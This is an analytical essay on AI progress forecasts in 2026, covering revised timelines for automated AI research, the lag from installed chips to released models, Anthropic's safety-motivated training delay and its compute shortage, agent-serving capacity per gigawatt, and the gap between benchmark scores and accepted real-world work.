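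There is some sign that it is. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of text right after pretraining. Since February 2026, the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning can't explain this directly, because it comes after pretraining. Larger pretraining runs could explain it, and so could more training on similar material, since the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Researchers credited people with the ideas for at least one of these models, so if AI contributed, it probably mostly helped carry them out.

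### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in 2026, moving them both earlier and later. Two of its milestones are easy to confuse. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

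| Date | Record of AI 2027 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% of the predicted pace | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace | slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | speed-up from AI 5 months ahead of the scenario | a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

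AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that scores on a standard coding test had risen more slowly than predicted. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier.

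The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that relies less on test scores. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracted 1, and assumed that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the factor needed for an automated coder at 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. His inputs came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much the tools help them.

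METR's report then changed the forecasts more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) counted 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and so calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

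A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a larger speed-up in software progress. Each year, fivefold growth in training compute adds 2.3 doublings of effective compute, and the usual rate of algorithmic progress adds 1.5, for a total of 3.8. Progress 1.7 times as fast would add 6.5. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply 4.2 of those doublings, nearly three times their old rate. If labour gets two-thirds of the weight, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 4.7 times as productive. They report a twelvefold gain, more than twice what is needed, so the estimate is at least possible.

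Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. When restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, their main model gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring those cases to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May makes the date later. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. All these forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows down, though the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

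The November dates depend heavily on one estimate about one company, which outsiders can't fully check. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, most of the reason for moving the dates forward disappears. The group's main model was already fragile. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) reports that changing one of the main model's 33 settings could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's simpler model has 8 settings, but it also predates the acceleration METR measured.

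Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though he finds it hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

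### When hardware stops setting the pace

Faster progress alone would not show that software has outrun hardware. Anthropic's training compute grew no faster than before, but it still grew, and so did the compute its researchers could use for experiments. It would be decisive if a developer's models kept improving at the same rate during a year when its research compute stayed flat.

On the figures above, methods would then have to supply all 3.8 doublings a year, so their efficiency would have to double about every three months. If Lifland and colleagues are right, methods at Anthropic are already improving slightly faster than that, but with a growing supply of chips for experiments. A developer could test whether that growth is necessary by regularly training a new model to match an older one and publishing the compute required. If that amount kept halving every three months while the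 company added no chips for research or training, and moved none over from serving customers, the pace of progress would no longer depend on adding hardware.

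## From installed chips to a released model

The release lag, from running chips to a public model, ranged from about three months to a year for the four models below. Asterisks mark inferred figures.

| Model | Chips available | Pretraining finished | Public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | May 2022* | August 2022 | March 2023 | 10 months* |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | February–April 2024* | April–June 2024* | July 2024 | 3–6 months* |
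| Grok 3 (xAI) | September 2024 | January 2025 | February 2025 | 5.5 months |
| Mythos (Anthropic) | June 2025* | by February 2026* | June 2026 | 12 months* |

Only Grok 3 has a public date for every step. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, the cluster used to train it, had 25,000 H100-equivalents running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. Musk announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete, and xAI released a beta version on 17 February. Running 100,000 H100s for four months at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed provides about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

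OpenAI disclosed when GPT-4 finished training but not when it started. If Nesov's estimate of the run's size is right, 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips would have needed about three months at a third of their peak speed. Meta said on 18 April 2024 that its largest Llama model was still training. The run took 72 days, so it began no earlier than February and ended by about the end of June. Both clusters may have been ready before training began, which would make the lags longer.

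The date for Mythos's chips is the least certain. Anthropic has not said where it trained the model. Nesov estimates about 200,000 H100s for a 2026 model, and the New Carlisle site passed that size in June 2025. If Anthropic used several smaller sites, it could have started earlier. The release date is also uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company held the model back from February to June 2026, but METR had already published a result for a preview version in May.

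GPT-4 and Grok 3 each took three or four months to pretrain. OpenAI then spent seven months on GPT-4 before releasing it, while xAI spent six weeks on Grok 3.

### What fills the months

A new cluster has to run reliably before a long training run can make much progress on it. Meta's paper on Llama 3 records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, the run would stop about every half hour. Engineers handle these interruptions by saving the model's state often and restarting automatically. Meta kept its run going more than 90% of the time despite the interruptions.

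Pretraining comes next. Amodei said in late 2024 that it can take months on tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Then people score the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give better ones. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning. These later stages are harder to schedule because a model's abilities and manner can change unpredictably from one version to the next. Anthropic had planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that November Amodei said only that it would arrive at some point. The company never released a model under that name.

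Safety tests can take days or months. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. They tested it for almost a week and found it less capable than they had feared, so the release slipped only slightly, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Under its own rules, Anthropic must temporarily weaken a model or postpone its release if the model crosses the company's danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

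A developer also needs enough chips to serve the finished model, and Anthropic was short of them in 2026. That shortage makes it hard to tell why a release was late. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among the costly choices Anthropic made for safety. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

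These stages delay each model but have less effect on the number of models. Once pretraining ends, the developer can start another run on the same cluster while other staff tune and test the pretrained model.

### Why developers don't train for longer

A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early with the chips it has. It can also wait, and train for a shorter time with more chips and better methods. Suppose that the effective compute a developer can apply per month grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that each run keeps the chips and methods it started with. For runs that end on the same date, the result depends on the length *L*, in years:

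**effective compute ∝ *L* × *g*^(−*L*)**

A longer run has more time to compute, but it starts with worse equipment. The best length is:

***L* = 1 ÷ ln *g***

The computing capacity of the largest site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, and Epoch AI estimates a factor of 2.8 a year for better methods. The last row of the table uses the faster pace of 4.2 doublings a year implied by Lifland and colleagues' reading of the METR report on Anthropic.

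| What improves while the developer waits | Growth per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 3.3 times | 10 months |
| Chips, and methods at the usual pace | 9.2 times | 5.4 months |
| Chips, and methods at Anthropic's recent pace | about 60 times | 2.9 months |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. Missing the best length by a few months reduces effective compute only slightly. At the usual pace, a three-month run and a nine-month run that end on the same day give the same effective compute, although the longer one performs about 65% more operations. This makes the reports of two-month runs more plausible and suggests that runs will stay short if methods keep improving quickly. In practice, a developer can add chips or adopt some new methods partway through a run, so the formula somewhat underestimates the effective compute of long runs.

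### New models without new clusters

Pretraining produces a base model, which a developer can train further as often as it likes. In the clearest example, Nesov gives evidence that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from one pretraining run. If he is right, that one base model would have supported 18 months of releases, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

Further training is also easier than pretraining to fit around other work, because it doesn't always need one large block of chips and a developer can pause it and resume later. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson suspects that the large companies do some of it at night or other quiet times, on chips that serve customers during the day.

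A developer can also pretrain again on a cluster it already has, since six two-month runs would fit into a year. OpenAI may have done this in 2026. It released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after GPT-6 Astra, and its pretraining researchers described new ideas for the later model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The dates and version numbers don't show which of these models share a base model.

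### Dating hardware from releases

Matching a model to the hardware running on its release date usually overstates the hardware used to train it. When capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, a lag of 5.5 months makes the hardware look 1.7 times too large, and a lag of a year makes it look 3.3 times too large. For example, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents on the day xAI released Grok 3, six weeks after the model's pretraining had ended.

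Reusing a base model makes the error much larger. Nesov estimates that the run behind GPT-4o used 32,000 H100s. When GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI was weeks away from having 1.74 million H100-equivalents, more than 50 times as many. Some of the newer chips contributed through later training, so 32,000 understates the total used for GPT-5.1. But a forecaster who plotted its ability against OpenAI's fleet would conclude that a huge increase in pretraining had produced the improvement, when GPT-5.1 may have had no more pretraining than GPT-4o.

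New hardware takes time to show up in public models, so the lack of a released model trained on it doesn't mean it has had no effect. Alderson argued at the end of 2025 that critics of AI spending were overlooking this lag. He estimated that it takes at least a month to get a finished chip running and at least six more to train a model, so that public models reflect the hardware of about a year earlier. On that basis, he thought Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, both from November 2025, were products of the chips installed by the end of 2024.

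His six-month minimum is too long for the fastest developers, since xAI went from installed chips to a public release in less time. His conclusion about Opus 4.5 still holds up fairly well. New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in late June 2025, and even at xAI's speed, a model pretrained there would have come out in December. But Anthropic could have used the site for the later stages of training Opus 4.5, so the model may not have depended on 2024 hardware alone.

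### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed rules for frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. Three of them affect how soon chips are put to use.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security projects and setting up new computing systems to guard the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its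 latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no end date and does not affect models already on sale.

The third step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

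Outsiders can't easily check the training delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one pretraining run and moved its chips to later training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches similarly points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But in its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates.

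The public will not notice the delay for some time. The stages after pretraining took six weeks for Grok 3 and seven months for GPT-4. If pretraining starts in January 2027 and takes two or three months, a similar range for the later stages would put the model's release between about May and November. The release pause could push it back further.

### How six weeks become three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which means Anthropic makes up about 93 to 95% of the lost time. He thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

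Research continues while a pretraining run is delayed. Staff can use the chips meant for the run to do more experiments or to improve existing models, and the run benefits from whatever they have found by the time it starts. At the usual rates of improvement in chips and methods, a run that starts six weeks late has about 30% more effective compute than one of the same length that started on time.

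Anthropic loses the new model's help during the weeks when it would otherwise have had it. That loss could be small. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current one, doing without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days. The loss would be much larger if the new model were a big improvement, or if researchers could learn what they needed only from a full-size run. Lifland's figure therefore depends on how much progress can continue without a new base model, which is also the main point of disagreement about whether software can advance faster than hardware.

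The 14-day wait is shorter than the training delay but has a larger effect in the same model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The training delay happens once, while the wait applies to each new AI model and directly slows the process in which AI helps to build better AI.

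Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

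Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company with a three-month lead could lose up to half of it in the race to release the next model while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes. That date would change even less if a competitor reached that point first.

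### What public models reveal about internal ones

A developer's internal models are at least as capable as its best public model. Past releases provide an estimate of the usual gap. Anthropic had Mythos for about four months before the public did. The time horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months. If a company always released its models after a four-month delay, its internal models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as its public models could. The gap could be wider at Anthropic, where progress has been faster than the trend.

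The minimum is more certain than any estimate of the gap, because an unreleased model may be unfinished, too expensive to serve, or no better than what is already on sale. When Opus 3.5 failed to appear in 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was holding back a strong model or had a disappointing one.

The pause on general release makes Anthropic's public models a poorer guide than before to what its chips have produced. The company can keep training its existing models and use the results internally, with a two-week wait before using them for capabilities research. If Anthropic releases nothing new in the spring of 2027, forecasters can infer very little from that.

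## Anthropic's shortage of compute in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than its chips could handle. It had ended 2025 with about 1.4 GW of computing capacity and annualised revenue of about $9 billion. By 6 April its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled in less than two months.

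Anthropic's hardware could not grow as fast as its revenue. Outside forecasters expected its power capacity to grow 3.6-fold over the whole of 2026, while its revenue more than tripled in a single quarter. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had ordered most of the chips for that spring when its sales were less than a tenth of their spring level.

Anthropic first encouraged people to use Claude at quieter times. From 13 to 28 March it doubled usage limits outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. in California (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). On 26 March it made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during those busy hours. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* quotes a staff member who attributed the change to growing demand. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), about 7% of users would hit limits they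 would not have hit before, but only about 2% of users on the most expensive plan would.

In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its growth had hurt reliability, especially at peak hours. GeekWire reported that OpenAI had told investors Anthropic made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough compute. Anthropic's stock market filing in October described a "compute-constrained environment" in which demand exceeded supply.

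### New contracts and the Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic announced four large supply deals in about five weeks, and most of the capacity was months or years away.

| Announced | Supplier | Capacity | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Google and Broadcom | about 3.5 GW | 2027 |
| 10 April | CoreWeave | not disclosed | later in 2026 |
| Late April | Amazon | up to 5 GW | some by June, nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
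| May | SpaceX | more than 300 MW | within a month |

The Google capacity comes through the chip designer Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Broadcom told regulators Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. The start date for the smaller deal is from CoreWeave (2026).

SpaceX could deliver quickly because Colossus 1 was already running. Musk said he was comfortable leasing it because his AI lab had moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

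Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes an immediate increase in usage limits to the SpaceX deal and other recent deals. The company doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers. This is the clearest evidence that a hardware shortage had been limiting use, since Anthropic eased the limits as soon as it had secured more chips.

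The shortage eased only partly. On 13 May Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, and on 14 September it replaced this with a permanent increase of 25%. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) points out that this was a 17% cut from the limits customers had become used to. Anthropic said so too when it announced the permanent increase.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), the original SpaceX agreement, which soon included part of Colossus 2, cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The payments come to $15 billion a year. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on all its computing in 2025, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

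Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if its payments covered only Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024. The payments also cover capacity at Colossus 2, so the real price is lower, but Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded their deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026 and would then pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year.

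The new terms also delay when either side can first give notice to end the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculate that this date moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027, although the contracts run into 2029.

Anthropic's current capacity is unclear. Taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI, in an April memo, expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026. Later forecasts were for 5 GW. The original 1.4 GW, Colossus 1 and Amazon's share for 2026 add up to only 2.7 GW. If Anthropic has reached 5 GW, the rest must have come from Colossus 2, CoreWeave and other contracts whose size in 2026 is not public.

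### The price of chip time

Epoch AI suspected that purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI caused the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices by May 2026. But in prices from the data company Ornn, rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), even though Anthropic's revenue tripled that quarter. H100 rents in this data began to rise only in early May, around the time of the Colossus lease.

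By October, an H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January, a B200 120% more and an H200 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. iXBT, using the same source, reports increases of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. iXBT's figures probably compare current rents with what ageing chips would normally rent for, since their range matches Asianet Newsable's range for that comparison.

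List prices rose too. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. These prices apply to customers without a long contract, whom a shortage affects first, since a developer with a three-year lease pays the old price until the lease ends.

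### Customers or research

Anthropic rationed its customers while most of its compute was doing something else. The table uses Tom's Hardware's estimates from the company's filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | at most 44% | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most 5% | at most 7% |
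| Training, research and internal use | at least 51% | at least 66% |

The shortage was therefore partly a choice. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them between serving customers, which brings in money now, and research, which produces the models that will attract customers next year. Anthropic argues in the filing that it needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety research uses the same pool, and in a sample week in July it got 6% of the compute for AI research and development.

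To double the compute for paying customers in early 2026 without getting more chips, Anthropic would have needed another 27% of its total compute, which would have cut the research share from 66% to 39%. If every research project had lost the same proportion of its compute, a three-month training run would have taken about five months. Research can use chips that customers leave idle at night, but during the working day research and customers compete for the same chips.

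Sales can grow much faster than the number of chips serving customers. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold, while its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic earned $6.84 in revenue per dollar of serving costs, up from $1.14. More efficient models may explain some of that increase. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage also held serving costs down, because Anthropic couldn't spend money on chips it didn't have.

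Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. thezvi attributes this mainly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, so the slower growth is not proof of a compute shortage either.

### How many agents a gigawatt can run

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, and a data centre can run only so many at once. One limit is arithmetic. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, so:

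**number of agents = FLOP/s achieved ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second for each agent)**

One gigawatt of IT power can run enough GB200 chips to equal 1.21 million H100s, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Nesov estimates that a leading model of 2026 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, and his target speed is 80 tokens per second for each user. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so a reasonable guess is that they achieve 20% of their peak speed:

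**1.21 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 1.3 × 10^12 × 80) ≈ 2.3 million agents**

The other limit is memory. Each agent needs space for working notes on its context, the text it is currently taking into account. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.09 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt runs about 6,650 racks, each with about 7 terabytes for these notes. If the notes take up 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs 10 gigabytes, so a gigawatt has room for about 4.7 million agents. The 100 kilobytes is an assumption, and the true figure for a particular model could be several times higher or lower.

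| Model and context | Arithmetic allows | Memory allows | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 model, 100,000 tokens | 2.3 million | 4.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 2026 model, 1 million tokens | 2.3 million | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| Three times as many active parameters, 100,000 tokens | 770,000 | 4.7 million | 770,000 |
| A tenth as many active parameters, 100,000 tokens | 23 million | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |
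| Same ability one year later, 100,000 tokens | 3.9 million | 4.7 million | 3.9 million |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of a 2.8-fold yearly reduction in training compute from better methods. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, so if the two shrink in proportion, the model shrinks only by the square root of 2.8, or about 1.7 times. A second year of such gains would raise the arithmetic limit to 6.4 million agents, and memory would become the tighter limit unless the notes shrank too.

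These figures are probably too high for agents that read a lot, because the formula counts only the tokens they write. The figures also assume new chips, while Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 had about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, almost 30% less than GB200s provide.

The closest published estimate is Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, which has 600,000 AI researchers each producing 430 tokens a second on about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At the same throughput per H100-equivalent, a gigawatt of GB200s could run 4.3 million agents at 80 tokens a second each, nearly twice the result above. Dean expected the best model to be much smaller by that point in the forecast, which could explain the difference.

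Neither number is a count of human jobs. An agent can run all week, so 2.3 million agents could work as many hours as 9.7 million people with 40-hour weeks if customers spread their work evenly over day and night. Anthropic's peak-hour limits show that customers don't. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### Able to do a job, but not everywhere at once

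Suppose a new model could do useful work for 30 million office workers, and each wanted one agent running throughout the same working day. At 2.3 million agents per gigawatt, the agents would need 13 GW. If the developer used only 27% of its compute to serve paying customers, as Anthropic did, it would need about 48 GW in total. The world had about 30 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026. If each agent had a million tokens of context, the agents alone would need 64 GW.

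Forecasters who predict when a model will be able to do a job should therefore also estimate how many copies of it the available chips can run. This estimate hardly matters for a job that only a few thousand specialists do, but if tens of millions of people do the job, widespread use could come a year or more after a capable model exists, even if every employer wanted it immediately.

Cost is a weaker obstacle than the number of chips, at least by this calculation. At Nebius's October price for a B200, which has nearly the same processor as a GB200, a gigawatt of chips would cost about $4 million an hour. That is $1.80 an hour per agent, or nearly $9 with a million tokens of context. Customers would pay more because the developer adds its margin. Prices would also rise if employers tried to put 30 million agents to work at once, because they would bid against each other for the same chips.

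People who expect a shorter delay point out that the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. In September 2026 Anthropic said that tasks cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical work cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The company attributed both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had kept its profit margins. If the newer models are at least as capable, the price of the older models' abilities fell by at least these amounts.

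These figures come from the company and cover single upgrades, so they don't establish a yearly rate. If Anthropic cut costs by 40% twice a year, they would fall 2.8-fold annually, and a task that was ten times too expensive would become affordable in a little over two years. Higher chip rents would slow the decline. A developer that needs 40% less chip time but pays 35% more per hour saves only 19%.

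Falling prices also help least with the newest abilities, which tend to arrive in large, expensive models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Pro subscribers could use it only until 17 November and for at most half of their weekly limit, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon uses about six times as much of a subscriber's allowance per step as the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*. Agents that need the largest model will be scarce at first, though agents that can do their job with last year's abilities may already be cheap.

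Other companies' customers were also running into limits by December. Users of Google's most expensive plans reported that their allowances had shrunk by about 40% on 1 December. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that OpenAI changed how it counts use of GPT-6.2, so that subscribers could reach their limits up to 40% faster, but that OpenAI said it was correcting a billing mistake. Neither change is good evidence of a chip shortage, because a company may also tighten limits to earn more from heavy users.

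Anthropic's shortage could turn into a surplus in 2027. The company warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that about 80% of the spending in an earlier version of the filing was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Because it would have to pay for unused chips anyway, Anthropic would have good reason to cut prices, raise usage limits or give more compute to research.

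## Software and freelance work: test results and usable work

Cheaper and more plentiful chips would let Anthropic run more agents, but customers need usable work. A model can do well on a test and still produce work that a client would reject. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about 64% of a sample of bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. In autumn 2025, it matched the professionals on 1.7% of real freelance projects.

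### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 projects. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, as samples of past work. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and simple games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

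An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three judges then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of the judges rate the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. Judges agreed 94% of the time, but agreement was easy when nearly all the AI work failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

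The best agent of October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

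The rise to 15.8% came from both better models and a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts until the first one fixed them. A customer could use the same set-up, so the higher scores still reflect what AI can deliver, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

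The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and some work that judges can't easily assess in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole digital profession.

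### Tests that models had already solved

Scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, models went from scoring about 20% to nearly solving the benchmark in 15 months. Both benchmarks test real but narrow skills. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 fixes to twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI notes that most of the bugs are simple.

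A project wouldn't necessarily accept a fix that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had once accepted, and rejected about a third of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some AI fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

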